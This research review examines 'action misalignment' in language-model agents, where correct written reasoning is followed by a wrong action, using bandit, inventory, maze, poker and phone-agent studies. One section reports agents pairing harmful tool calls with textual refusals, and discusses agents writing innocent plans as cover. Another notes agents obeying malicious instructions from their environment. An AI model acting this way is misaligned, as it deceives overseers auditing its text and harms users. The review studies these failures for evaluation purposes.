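# Action misalignment in language-model agents: correct reasoning followed by the wrong action

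## What action misalignment is and how it is recognised

Action misalignment occurs when a language-model agent's written reasoning names the right next step but the agent then takes a different, wrong action. This matters partly because people judge agents by their reasoning. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that operate phones, warns that a user who trusts a plausible explanation may authorise a harmful action. It also matters for repairing agents, because better planning will not help where the plan was already right. Researchers have looked for the failure in simple choice problems, inventory management, phone use and tool calls. It is less clear whether it occurs mainly in actions that end a task, in agents not trained for their task, and in agents that work from images.

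### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that assembles the model's prompt, runs the tools and returns the results. At each step the agent reads an observation, such as a web page or the output of a program, writes a reasoning trace, emits an action and receives the next observation. The reasoning trace is free text, and the part that states the intended next action is the plan. The action is machine-readable, with a type (click, search, submit) and arguments (coordinates, text, values). The harness executes only the action, so a correct plan has no effect unless the action carries it out.

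*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a loop in which the model, after each tool result, may call another tool, ask the user for clarification or return a final response. Terminating actions, such as a submit command, a stop, a report or a final answer, end the loop. After a wrong click, the agent sees an unexpected screen and has a chance to recover, but after a wrong terminating action it usually receives no further observation.

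Many agents are vision-language models, which take images such as screenshots or camera frames as input along with text. These agents often have to turn a described target, such as "the Send button", into the exact coordinates or identifier that the action needs, a step called grounding. An agent that calls a tool by name doesn't have to supply coordinates, so it can't make coordinate errors.

### Why the reasoning does not settle the action

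Write x for everything the agent has in front of it at a step (the instruction, the current observation and the history), z for the reasoning trace and a for the action. The model generates z first and a second. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, a paper on training phone and desktop agents, write the probability of the pair as

p(z, a | x) = p(z | x) · p(a | x, z)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any two outputs that a model produces in this order. The factor p(z | x) is the probability of the reasoning in that situation, and p(a | x, z) is the probability of the action given both the situation and the reasoning. The action would always follow the plan only if p(a | x, z) were zero for every action that does not carry out z, and the equation does not require this. The action also depends directly on x, so a habit associated with a certain kind of screen can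 override the stated plan. Cai and colleagues show an agent that states it will tap a visible + button and then outputs a command to launch the app.

In an invented example, an agent is filling in an online form. It concludes that every required field has a value, so the form is complete and the next step is to submit it. It then scrolls down the page instead.

A model's reasoning text strongly influences its action but does not fully control it, at least in tests of one fairly small model in one maze. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the open model gpt-oss-20b move in one of four directions through a small maze drawn in text. They took the prompt from one decision, attached part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move, and forced the model to choose. It gave the move from the transplanted reasoning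 a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, and the move from the actual prompt 0.13 to 0.17. In a second test, they added a sentence asserting that the model's runner-up move was correct. The model switched to that move every time if its probability for its original final move was still below 0.7, but only 62.5% of the time once that probability had reached 0.95. Some of this resistance may be sensible, since the added text could be wrong for the position.

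Any closer tie between z and a has to come from training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to reproduce example outputs, which for agents are usually recorded steps with their reasoning and actions. The usual objective is to match the example. *Do What You Say* (2025), which covers robot models that write a plan before they move, treats agreement between plan and movement as a separate objective. It notes that without this objective, the robot may pursue a different subgoal from the one it wrote.

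In reinforcement learning, the model tries a step or a whole task, a scoring rule rewards or penalises the result, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalised ones less likely. If the rule scores only the action, training doesn't directly push the plan and action to agree. In common implementations, it also penalises the correct plan that came before a wrong action, a problem that Cai and colleagues' training method addresses. According to Dong and colleagues, developers of phone agents have moved towards reinforcement learning because supervised fine-tuning needs a lot of expert-labelled data and works poorly on unfamiliar tasks.

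An untrained agent, by contrast, is a general model used as an agent without fine-tuning on that environment or its set of actions. It is untrained only in this sense, since it has normally had plenty of training of both kinds. It has to learn the available actions and their format from the prompt.

### Three judgments about a step

Cai and colleagues score a step with three yes-or-no judgments, where 1 means yes:

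- T: the plan names a right next step.
- A: the emitted action is itself a right move, given the task and the situation the agent is in.
- C: the action carries out the stated plan.

In the form example, where the right next step is to submit, the combinations look like this.

| T | A | C | What the agent does | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Plans to click Submit and clicks it | Success |
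| **1** | **0** | **0** | **Plans to click Submit and scrolls** | **Action misalignment** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Plans to click Submit, aims at the button and lands just outside its edge | Correct plan, imprecise attempt |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Plans to click Submit and presses Enter, which also sends the form | Harmless mismatch |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Plans to scroll for a missing field and scrolls | Wrong plan, faithfully executed |
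| 0 | 1 | 0 | Plans to scroll and clicks Submit | Right action, wrong reasoning |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Plans to scroll and closes the page | Wrong plan, and a different wrong action |

The remaining combination, T = 0 with A = 1 and C = 1, would require a wrong plan that produces a valid action when followed faithfully, which should almost never happen.

C adds information even when T = 1 and A = 0, because plans are less exact than actions. If they were equally exact, a wrong action would always differ from a correct plan, and C would be redundant. But "Click Submit" contains no coordinates, so an agent can attempt exactly what it wrote and still miss. When Cai and colleagues judged such steps by hand, they set C = 0 if the action targeted a different element or operation from the one in the plan. They set C = 1 if it targeted the stated element or text but failed because of a boundary miss or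 the state of the interface. The distinction is imperfect, since a click meant for Submit that lands on a neighbouring Cancel button gets C = 0, although the cause may be the same imprecision that elsewhere gives C = 1.

Dong and colleagues' execution gap is the share of steps with correct reasoning and a wrong action. It has no separate test for C, so it can include near misses as well as action misalignment.

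Studies commonly compare the model's action with a single recorded reference, so they can count a harmless step as a failure. On one shopping screen in Cai and colleagues' tests, a model clicked a valid part of a product picture, but the automatic check marked the click wrong because it was too far from the reference point.

For tool calls, C can be divided into four types. The scoring instructions in *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) distinguish calling a different tool from the one declared, calling the declared tool with different parameter values, not making a declared call, and making a call with no declared intent. They also warn against counting a call as missing too early, because an agent may announce a call, reason a little more and then make it.

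The largest source of trouble in recognising action misalignment is identifying the model's plan. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker and compared the decision in their text with the action they emitted. A program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch in 26.4% of the decisions it could read for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the models had to write their decision on a labelled line, the rates were 0.7% and 1.8%. Free reasoning mentions several options, and the program often picked up the wrong one. The labelled line may also make the models more consistent, since they commit to a decision right before acting, so the low rates may not hold for agents that write freely. Even so, a high mismatch rate from phrase-matching alone is weak evidence of action misalignment.

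Agreement between an agent's stated action and its actual one does not guarantee that the action is correct. Haiku almost always did what its labelled line stated, but in Wang's detailed run only 62.1% of its decisions matched the reference action, which came from a simplified rule about the odds. Judged on C alone, Haiku would have looked close to perfect.

### Failures that resemble it

Wang is mostly interested in wrong plans that the agent faithfully executes. In one poker hand, however, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning and a break-even chance of 16.7%, then restated a rule to raise whenever the first figure exceeded the second by more than five percentage points. This reasoning implied the right action, a raise, but Haiku then announced a call. Errors of this type made up 33.4% of the 653 that Wang could analyse.

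Whether such a case counts as action misalignment depends on how the plan is defined. If the plan is the stated next action, it was already wrong (T = 0), and the error occurred before the agent acted. If the plan is what the reasoning implies, the same step could count as a correct plan followed by a wrong action. The broader term "knowing-doing gap" covers both cases, because it means that a model states or computes the right choice and then does not make it. It also covers three illustrative cases from Okcu and colleagues' maze, in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose it anyway. Those reports came from separate queries, so they do not show that the agent's reasoning trace contained the right plan.

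Unfaithful reasoning is a separate problem, in which the reasoning does not reflect the process that produced the action. It is sometimes visible, as when the reasoning points to one action and the agent emits another that happens to be right. Dong and colleagues call the share of such steps the reasoning gap. Often it is invisible, because a step can score 1 on all three judgments while the text only accompanies a choice the model had already made. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced a move each time. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the trace. In 99.87% of the 753 decisions where the text also contained an explicit commitment, the preference had settled before that commitment, by a median of 523 tokens (the word fragments that a model generates one at a time). The text still matters, since their transplants also show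 that changing it changes the move. But C = 1 means only that the plan and the action agree, so it does not establish that the plan caused the action.

The same limit applies to motive. An agent that openly adopts an aim its user does not share, and pursues it, has a wrong plan and carries it out. But an agent that wrote an innocent plan as cover and deliberately did something else would score T = 1, A = 0, C = 0, the same as one that acted wrongly by mistake. Some steps in *Lumen-bench* (2026) raise this concern. Of 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call, 8.57% combined a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection in the text. Someone who audited only the text could record a safe refusal. The mismatch alone is not enough to tell whether anything like intent was behind it. Showing that the model departed from its plan deliberately would require further evidence,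 such as wrong actions that consistently served some other goal.

### Other meanings of the term

Several papers from 2026 use "misaligned action" much more broadly. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones et al., 2026) applies it to any action that departs from what the user intended. In 562 of the 1,000 such actions in its benchmark, the agent was obeying malicious instructions from its environment. The paper's detector does not need the reasoning trace, so it cannot establish whether the plan was right. She et al. likewise count an agent that sends Daniel $30 when the user wanted to request $30 from him, whatever its reasoning stated. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) reserves "action misalignment" for physical behaviour that violates human preferences even though the plan seems correct, such as crushing a bag of chips while picking it up. It uses "reasoning-action misalignment"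 for disagreement between reasoning and action. From here on, this report uses "action misalignment" only in the narrow sense (T = 1, A = 0, C = 0).

The narrow failure also goes by other names, and their definitions affect how common it looks. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses "action mismatch" for actions that contradict the agent's reasoning. *MemGen* (2025) includes final answers that contradict the reasoning before them, so it also covers terminating actions. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents on diagnostic investigations, reports a prevalence of 13.2% for "reasoning-action mismatch", but that label applies to any contradiction, whether or not the reasoning was right.

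*V-ICAL Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a far lower figure for vision-language agents playing games: the conversion of a chosen step into an action was blamed in only 0 to 1.8% of cases, depending on the model. The paper assigns each failure to the earliest stage that materially explains it, so a slip between plan and action counts only if the agent had first understood the task, read the screen correctly and planned well. This rule is close to requiring T = 1, but it can also miss slips in runs where something else went wrong earlier. Because the tasks differ too, we cannot tell from the two figures whether agents that work from images are more or less prone to the failure.

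## Bandit and inventory tasks: working out the best choice and making another

In a simple choice problem, the right answer follows from a short calculation, so researchers can check an agent's reasoning and its action separately. *LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) used one such problem to measure the knowing-doing gap. The model calculated correctly in about nine out of ten decisions but still usually chose a different option. Later papers often cite this result as evidence that models fail to act on what they know. It is weaker evidence for action misalignment, because a model can calculate correctly and still write down the wrong plan.

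Schmied and colleagues credit the idea to two benchmarks from 2024, by Paglieri and colleagues and by Ruoss and colleagues, in which models played games such as grid worlds and Atari titles. The models could describe the task, or the consequences of their moves, and still play badly. Schmied and colleagues turned to bandits because those games were too complex to show how often this happened.

### The bandit and its scoring rule

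A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each arm gives random rewards around its own fixed average, which the player does not know. The player has a limited number of pulls and wants the largest total reward. Pulling the arm that looks best so far earns reward now, while trying a less familiar arm gives information that may increase later rewards.

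The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, handles this trade-off by adding a bonus for unfamiliarity to each arm's average. In Schmied and colleagues' form, the score of arm a after t pulls is

score(a) = mean(a) + α · √(log t / N(a))

Here mean(a) is the arm's average reward so far, N(a) is the number of times the player has pulled it, and α sets the size of the bonus. The player pulls the arm with the highest score. An untried arm has N(a) = 0 and therefore an infinite score, so a player following UCB tries every arm once before comparing any of them.

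Suppose a player has made 22 pulls. Arm A has an average of 0.6 over 20 pulls, and arm B has an average of 0.5 over 2 pulls. With α = √2, a common choice, and the natural logarithm, the scores are:

- A: 0.6 + √(2 × ln 22 / 20) = 0.6 + 0.56 = 1.16
- B: 0.5 + √(2 × ln 22 / 2) = 0.5 + 1.76 = 2.26

UCB picks B because two pulls give little evidence of how good B is. A greedy player, who always takes the best average so far, picks A.

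### How often the right calculation led to the right choice

Schmied and colleagues gave the task to Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, with coloured buttons as the arms. In the prompt, they listed the rewards so far and told the model to write down the UCB algorithm, compute every button's score and choose accordingly. The model played 64 games of 50 steps, for a total of 3,200 decisions.

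To measure "knowing", the researchers compared the scores the model computed in its reasoning with the true scores. They counted the reasoning as correct if the same button had the highest score in both. They did not require exact values because the model often got logarithms and square roots slightly wrong.

To score "doing", they sorted the emitted actions into three groups. An action was optimal if its button had the highest UCB score, greedy if its button had the highest UCB score among those already tried, and "other" otherwise. A button that met both definitions counted as optimal.

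This definition of greedy is narrower than the everyday one because an action can count as greedy only while at least one button remains untried. Once the model has tried every button, the greedy button is also the optimal one. In the example above, choosing A would have counted as "other", because B has the higher score and the player has already tried it.

The percentages below are shares of all decisions.

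| | Optimal action | Greedy action | Other action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% | 90.3% |
| Incorrect reasoning | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The paper reports the rate of correct reasoning as 87% in its main text and 89% in its appendix, but the cells of its figure add up to 90%. The main text also presents 58% greedy and 21% optimal as shares of the decisions with correct reasoning, but they are shares of all decisions. Among decisions with correct reasoning, about 64% of actions were greedy, 24% optimal and 12% neither.

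Nearly two-thirds of all decisions were greedy, and in every one of them the model passed over a button it had never tried. The calculation was easy in those cases because any untried button has an infinite score. When several untried buttons tie at infinity, the definitions do not specify how to count a choice between them, so some of the "other" actions may have been right.

The researchers also tried stronger prompts, instructing the model to put untried buttons first and stating that an infinite score is strictly better than any other. The results were similar, so an unclear instruction is probably not the main explanation.

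### A slip, or a preference for what has already paid?

The paper includes one full response. After 11 pulls, the model has tried only the blue and green buttons. It calculates a score of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, and gives each of the other buttons a score of infinity, noting that it will explore them later. It then writes that green has the highest score and outputs green. It ends by writing that the untried buttons have high priority, but that green's score is high enough to justify another try.

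This is a wrong plan carried out faithfully, according to the three judgments from the previous section (T = 0, A = 0, C = 1). The model said it would choose green and then chose green. It made the error earlier, when it went from the scores to the stated choice, as Haiku did in its poker hand.

We do not know how typical this response is, because the researchers compared the model's scores with its action and did not check the choice it stated in between. In 68.7% of all decisions, the scores were correct but the action was not optimal. That figure is roughly an upper limit on action misalignment in this experiment, and the true share could be close to zero.

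One objection is that reproducing a calculation doesn't show that the model knows the best choice. UCB is a textbook algorithm and the prompt asked for it by name, so a model might fill in the steps without using the results to choose. The printed response gives this objection some support. Green's seven rewards average 0.79, not the 0.92 that the model wrote, and blue's score should be about 1.6 by the model's own formula. Stronger evidence is that the model wrote "infinity" for several buttons and then named green as the highest.

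Still, the calculation may have influenced the action. The model took the optimal action in 24% of decisions after correct reasoning and in 6% after incorrect reasoning. But some steps may have been easier, which would make both correct reasoning and optimal actions more likely. The transplants by Okcu and colleagues also suggest that written reasoning can influence an action, though neither result proves that the model knew which action was best.

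We can classify a step as action misalignment without settling whether the model knew the better choice, because the classification depends only on what the agent wrote and did. It is well supported that the model wrote scores that implied another choice, but the data don't establish the popular summary that it "knew better".

Another objection is that greedy choices reflect a preference rather than a slip, and the pattern of errors fits this. Random slips would scatter across the buttons, but after correct reasoning, greedy actions outnumbered "other" actions by more than five to one. The same tendency appeared when models weren't asked to use UCB. In ordinary games with ten buttons, the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 (the numbers give billions of parameters) tried about 65% of the buttons on average and then largely stopped exploring. Exploration levelled off in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models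 too, and doubling the game to 100 steps did not restart it in the Gemma models tested. Making agents try every button once at the start greatly improved performance.

Greedy choices do not always lead to worse results, either. With 20 buttons and only 50 steps, the 9B and 27B models lost less reward than UCB, which has to try every button once in its first 20 steps. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short games. In the main experiment, however, the model was instructed to follow UCB, so a greedy choice was wrong by the terms of the task. If the model does prefer greedy choices, that preference probably shapes its plan as well as its action, and a check that compares the two would often find no mismatch.

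### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning. At each step the model wrote its reasoning and its choice. It received the chosen button's reward, with a penalty of 5 if the program could find no valid choice in the text. The reward applied to the reasoning and action together and did not depend on whether they agreed. An extra term kept the model close to its original version.

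The researchers trained the models for 30,000 updates on a pool of 512 bandits and tested them on bandits outside that pool. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best button. Training lowered the 2B model's regret and, with ten buttons, raised the share of buttons it tried by 12 percentage points. The model also copied the most frequent action in its history less often, with the rate falling from 70% to 35% when the history repeated an action up to ten times.

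The 2B model improved on two other tasks. In a film-recommendation bandit, where each step also describes a user, it went from barely matching random choice to roughly matching a version of UCB. In noughts and crosses, its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, on a scale where a loss is −1 and a win is 1.

The results for the 9B model are less clear. According to the main text, training lowered its regret, but the appendix reports that the untrained version did better in the main comparison. The suggested reason is that extra exploration can lose more reward than it gains within 50 steps.

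According to the abstract, the training also narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but these results do not show that directly. The researchers measured the gap in the 27B model because the smaller models struggled to compute the scores, whereas the training results come from the smaller models. More exploration would probably mean fewer greedy actions, but a model could explore more because its reasoning had changed, while still failing to act on that reasoning as often as before.

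After supervised fine-tuning, models can make good choices without writing out their reasoning. The researchers trained models on 32,000 games played by UCB, either with the calculations written out or with the actions alone. Both versions reached about the same regret as UCB.

### A small repeat with another model

In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a smaller scale. They compared the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PaperGuide-7B, a version trained to answer questions about scientific papers by drafting a plan and then following it. The test used three arms and again ran for 64 games of 50 steps.

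PaperGuide-7B chose the correct arm in 50.3% of the cases where its reasoning was correct, compared with 41.6% for its base model. This difference would be interesting if it held up, because the model was trained on reading papers rather than on bandit tasks.

However, the reasoning was correct on only 16.5% of steps for PaperGuide-7B and 13.7% for the base model. A random pick among three arms would be right about a third of the time, so both models did worse than guessing at working out the best choice. That suggests a problem with the calculation, its format or the scoring. The comparison also uses different steps for each model, roughly 530 for one and 440 for the other, and steps within a game are not independent. It is therefore weak evidence that the training narrowed the gap.

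### Inventory: the right diagnosis and the wrong order

Bandit tasks are artificial, and Gemma 2 is an old model. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested four much newer models on a longer task, in which each model runs purchasing for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Every week the model reads a dashboard, places an order and must write a rationale before the simulation advances.

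Costs depend on six things the agent cannot see directly: demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. The agent must infer them from noisy signs such as waiting times at the port. Sea freight starts at $4 a unit and takes at least three weeks, air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the following week, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. A random seed fixes all hidden events in advance, so the agent's choices affect how much a disruption costs but not whether it happens.

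To measure how much an agent lost by acting badly, Deb and Krishnan compared it with a reference policy that receives only the observations the agent receives. A policy with advance information about a port closure would order early and save money, so the difference in cost would combine the effect of missing information with the agent's failure to act on information it had. Each week, the reference policy updates the probability of every hidden state, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest option from a short menu.

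They also ran a simple policy that ignores all the warning signs and reorders up to a fixed stock level every week. An agent's skill score places its cost between the two:

skill = (cost of simple policy − cost of agent) / (cost of simple policy − cost of reference policy)

On one seed the simple policy cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple policy, Claude saved $562 and the reference policy saved $2,169, so Claude's skill score was 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. Scores can fall below 0, and they can also exceed 1 because the reference policy is good but not perfect.

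The knowing-doing rate uses the written rationales. A separate model read each rationale, without access to the hidden events, and listed the problems that it described as current. The rate is the share of correctly diagnosed problem weeks in which the importer still ran out of stock:

knowing-doing rate = P(stock runs out this week | the rationale names a real problem this week)

| Model | Hidden problems detected | Average skill score | Seeds on which it beat the simple policy | Knowing-doing rate |
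|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% |

All four models detected most problems, usually in the week the problems began, but their costs differed widely. On average, GPT-5.4 missed 38% of the saving that the reference policy achieved, and Claude Sonnet 5 missed 51%. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro achieved none of it on average and did worse than a policy that doesn't use warning signs.

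Some of that loss may come from incomplete knowledge rather than a failure to act on what the models knew. The reference policy had the true probabilities of each problem starting and persisting, while the models had only a verbal description. Identifying port congestion is also easier than estimating how long it will last, and a good order depends on both.

The knowing-doing rate is even harder to interpret. A shortage can result from an order placed weeks earlier. For every model, shortages were also more common in problem weeks that the model diagnosed than in those it didn't (34% against 19% for Claude Sonnet 5), presumably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to withstand. The rate also doesn't detect agents that avoid shortages by overspending, so Deb and Krishnan do not use it to rank the models.

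The examples show models responding too little and too much. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified port congestion. Six weeks later it had no stock left, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were in transit, even though the congestion was delaying deliveries. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by fixing its freight rate for four weeks, flying in units and ordering 80 more, although 117 were already on the way and demand was about 20 a week.

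In both runs the agent diagnosed the situation correctly, planned the wrong response and then carried out the plan described in its rationale. STOCKTAKE measures a broader failure, in which an agent understands the situation but responds badly. It cannot give a rate of action misalignment because it does not compare the order in the rationale with the order placed. The execution gap on phones is closer to action misalignment.

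### Whether the cause lies inside the model

Some examples look more like a true break between statement and action. In VideoGameBench, a benchmark in which vision-language models play video games, one agent states where the door is but keeps pressing a different direction. Even this agent may know where the door is but misjudge where its own character stands, in which case the button presses might fit its mistaken picture of the screen.

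Okcu and colleagues gave the model the whole maze as text, which removes that difficulty. Misreading an image cannot explain the three cases in which the model walked into a wall that it could correctly report. They also looked inside the model for signs that it had the relevant information when it made a bad move.

They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the model's position and other facts about the maze from its internal activations. They then used the model's moves to estimate how much it "valued" each position. Their belief-action gap is the difference in expected value, given the probes' outputs, between the best available move and the move the model chose. A gap of zero means the model chose the best move by those estimates.

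Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. But the probes identified the model's position less accurately after reasoning, with exact accuracy on unfamiliar states falling from 34.8% to 13.1%. The moves therefore became more consistent with the estimated beliefs, even though those beliefs did not become more accurate.

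The size of the gap is uncertain. On states held out from the fitting, the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for a random guess among four directions. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so 0.467 and 0.268 may not be on quite the same scale.

Researchers also asked the model about the maze partway through its reasoning. In 161 cases, its preferred move changed from a good one to a bad one. In 66 of those cases, it still answered all six questions about its current surroundings correctly, so losing track of those facts does not explain the change. The model may still have been wrong about something the questions did not cover, such as the route.

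A model can contain information without using it, so Okcu and colleagues tested for a causal role by editing the activations near the end of the reasoning. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activations over a 12-token stretch with those from another decision produced the intended move in at most 20.8% of cases. Changing the written reasoning had a much stronger effect.

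These results support the view that a model can have the relevant information available and still make a bad move. They do not identify an internal mechanism that causes this, and Okcu and colleagues do not claim that they do. The failed edits do not rule out such a mechanism, since it could lie in parts of the model that the researchers did not edit.

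## Phone agents: the right plan followed by the wrong tap

A phone agent's reasoning and its action usually refer to the same screen, so researchers can compare them step by step. Dong and colleagues did this for six agents in October 2025. In most of their tests, the reasoning pointed to the right action more often than the agent took it. The execution gap, which is the share of steps where the reasoning was right but the action was wrong, ranged from about 2% to 22%. These figures are closer to a measure of action misalignment than the bandit and inventory results, but they are still uncertain because a second model had to interpret the reasoning and because they include taps that narrowly missed the right button.

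### Four rates from two comparisons

The tests use recorded phone sessions. At each step the agent receives an instruction and a screenshot from the recording, sometimes with a history of earlier steps, and produces its reasoning and an action. The next screenshot comes from the recording whatever the agent did, so one mistake does not derail the rest of the session. The action in the recording is the reference, and Dong and colleagues calculate four rates from it:

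- **Exact Match** is the share of steps on which the emitted action equals the reference, in both type and arguments.
- **Ground-Truth Alignment** is the share of steps on which the action implied by the reasoning equals the reference.
- The **execution gap** is the share of steps on which the implied action equals the reference and the emitted action does not.
- The **reasoning gap** is the share of steps on which the emitted action equals the reference and the implied action does not.

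"Exact" is a little too strong for taps, because in one printed example a tap 50 pixels from the reference point counts as a match.

Suppose an agent works through ten recorded steps of sending a message to a friend called Ana.

| Number of steps | Reference action | Action the reasoning implies | Emitted action | Reasoning right? | Action right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Various | Same as reference | Same as reference | Yes | Yes |
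| 1 | Tap "Ana" | Tap "Ana" | Tap "Anna", one row below | Yes | No |
| 1 | Tap Send | Tap Send | Scroll down | Yes | No |
| 1 | Press Back | Scroll up | Press Back | No | Yes |
| 1 | Press Home | Open Settings | Open Settings | No | No |

The reasoning is right on eight of the ten steps, so Ground-Truth Alignment is 80%. The action is right on seven, so Exact Match is 70%. The execution gap is 20% and the reasoning gap is 10%.

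The steps on which both are right count equally towards the first two rates, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

Ground-Truth Alignment − Exact Match = execution gap − reasoning gap

This means that "the reasoning is more accurate than the actions" and "the execution gap is larger than the reasoning gap" are the same finding. Reasoning and actions can also have similar accuracies but often disagree on individual steps. One of the agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, scored 76.2% for reasoning and 76.1% for actions on one benchmark, but only one of the two was correct on about 11% of steps.

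### Turning free reasoning into an action

Calculating Ground-Truth Alignment requires determining which action a passage of reasoning implies. Dong and colleagues used AgentCPM-GUI-8B, an open model trained to operate phones, for this step. The model reads the agent's reasoning, the current screenshot and any history, then outputs the action to which it assigns the highest probability. The researchers compared that action with the reference using the same rule as for Exact Match.

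The evaluator needs the screenshot because a phrase such as "click the confirm button below" contains no coordinates. But the evaluator is itself a capable phone agent, so it may find the right action on the screen even when the reasoning does not specify one. Suppose an agent writes only that its message is ready to go, and then taps the emoji button. The screenshot shows a Send button, so the evaluator outputs a tap on it. The step counts as an execution gap, although the agent never wrote that it would tap Send.

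One way to measure this problem is to give the evaluator the same screenshots without the reasoning, or with reasoning from a different step, and count how often it still produces the reference action. Dong and colleagues do not report such a test.

The researchers compared the evaluator's judgments with people's. They chose 200 steps from each of three benchmarks and collected three agents' reasoning on each step, which gave 1,800 cases. The sample was stratified to roughly keep the original mix of action types while guaranteeing a minimum number of the rare ones. Two people independently judged whether each piece of reasoning implied the reference action, and the researchers kept only the 1,431 cases where both gave the same definite answer.

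The evaluator agreed with the human labels in 77% to 94% of these cases, depending on the agent and benchmark, and in about 86% overall. Its accuracy on all steps is probably lower, since the discarded fifth includes the cases that people found hard to judge. The people also saw the correct action before judging the reasoning, so they may have read vague reasoning generously, as the evaluator might.

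An error rate of 14% is high because most of the measured gaps are smaller. The largest execution gap, 21.8%, comes from an agent and benchmark on which the evaluator disagreed with people 21% of the time. Some errors will cancel out, because the evaluator can also mark correct reasoning as wrong. Dong and colleagues report only the overall agreement, so we cannot tell which kind of error was more common or correct the gaps for it.

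### The gaps on three benchmarks

The three benchmarks contain 19,401 steps. AITZ and AndroidControl use English-language tasks, and CAGUI uses 22 Chinese apps. All six agents are open vision-language models trained to operate screens. In their names, SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning and DPO for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Each cell gives the execution gap first and the reasoning gap second, as percentages of all steps.

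| Agent | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5 / 9.4 | 2.3 / 8.1 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.7 / 9.4 | 9.1 / 2.6 | 9.2 / 2.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.5 / 10.6 | 10.4 / 2.4 | 9.2 / 2.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 2.1 | 5.5 / 5.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3 / 5.1 | 21.8 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 4.7 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2 / 5.8 | 18.3 / 2.6 | 10.4 / 6.2 |

The execution gap is the larger of the two in 14 of the 18 combinations. Dong and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is turning correct reasoning into an action, but the figures support this only for some agents. GUI-Owl-7B took the wrong action on 39% of the CAGUI steps, and its reasoning counted as correct in 56% of those cases. AgentCPM-GUI-8B took the wrong action on 24% of the AITZ steps, but most of those errors came from wrong plans, and only 15% followed correct reasoning.

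In the other four combinations, right actions with wrong reasoning were more common than the reverse. These were AgentCPM-GUI-8B on AITZ and CAGUI, and the SFT and DPO versions of UI-TARS-7B on AITZ. Dong and colleagues suggest that these agents learned shortcuts during supervised fine-tuning, so they respond to a familiar screen with a familiar action regardless of their reasoning.

The reasoning gap may also include harmless mismatches. In the printed example, an agent looking for podcasts in the *New York Times* app writes that it will click the back button in the top left corner. It then presses the phone's own Back button, which is the reference action. Both buttons probably lead to the same page, so the mismatch looks harmless. The evaluator's listed inputs also omit the user's instruction, so if the reasoning leaves out a detail that the instruction supplies, the evaluator may infer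 the wrong action from reasoning that was adequate for the agent.

### Unfamiliar apps and larger models

The CAGUI results are the main evidence that phone agents have larger execution gaps when they lack training for the task. AgentCPM-GUI-8B, which was trained on Chinese apps, had a gap of 2.3%. The other five agents, which Dong and colleagues describe as untrained on this kind of data, had gaps of 9% to 22%.

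This comparison is hard to trust because the evaluator is the same model as the one trained agent. When tested as an agent, it took the right action on 91% of CAGUI steps, so on this benchmark it is especially able to fill in what another agent's reasoning left out, which would inflate the other agents' execution gaps. When it reads its own reasoning, it may repeat its own action, which would shrink its own gap. Both effects would exaggerate the benefit of training.

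The execution gap was larger on unfamiliar apps for only three of the five agents. For those three, it was roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as large on CAGUI as on AndroidControl, while for the SFT and DPO versions of UI-TARS-7B it was about the same on both.

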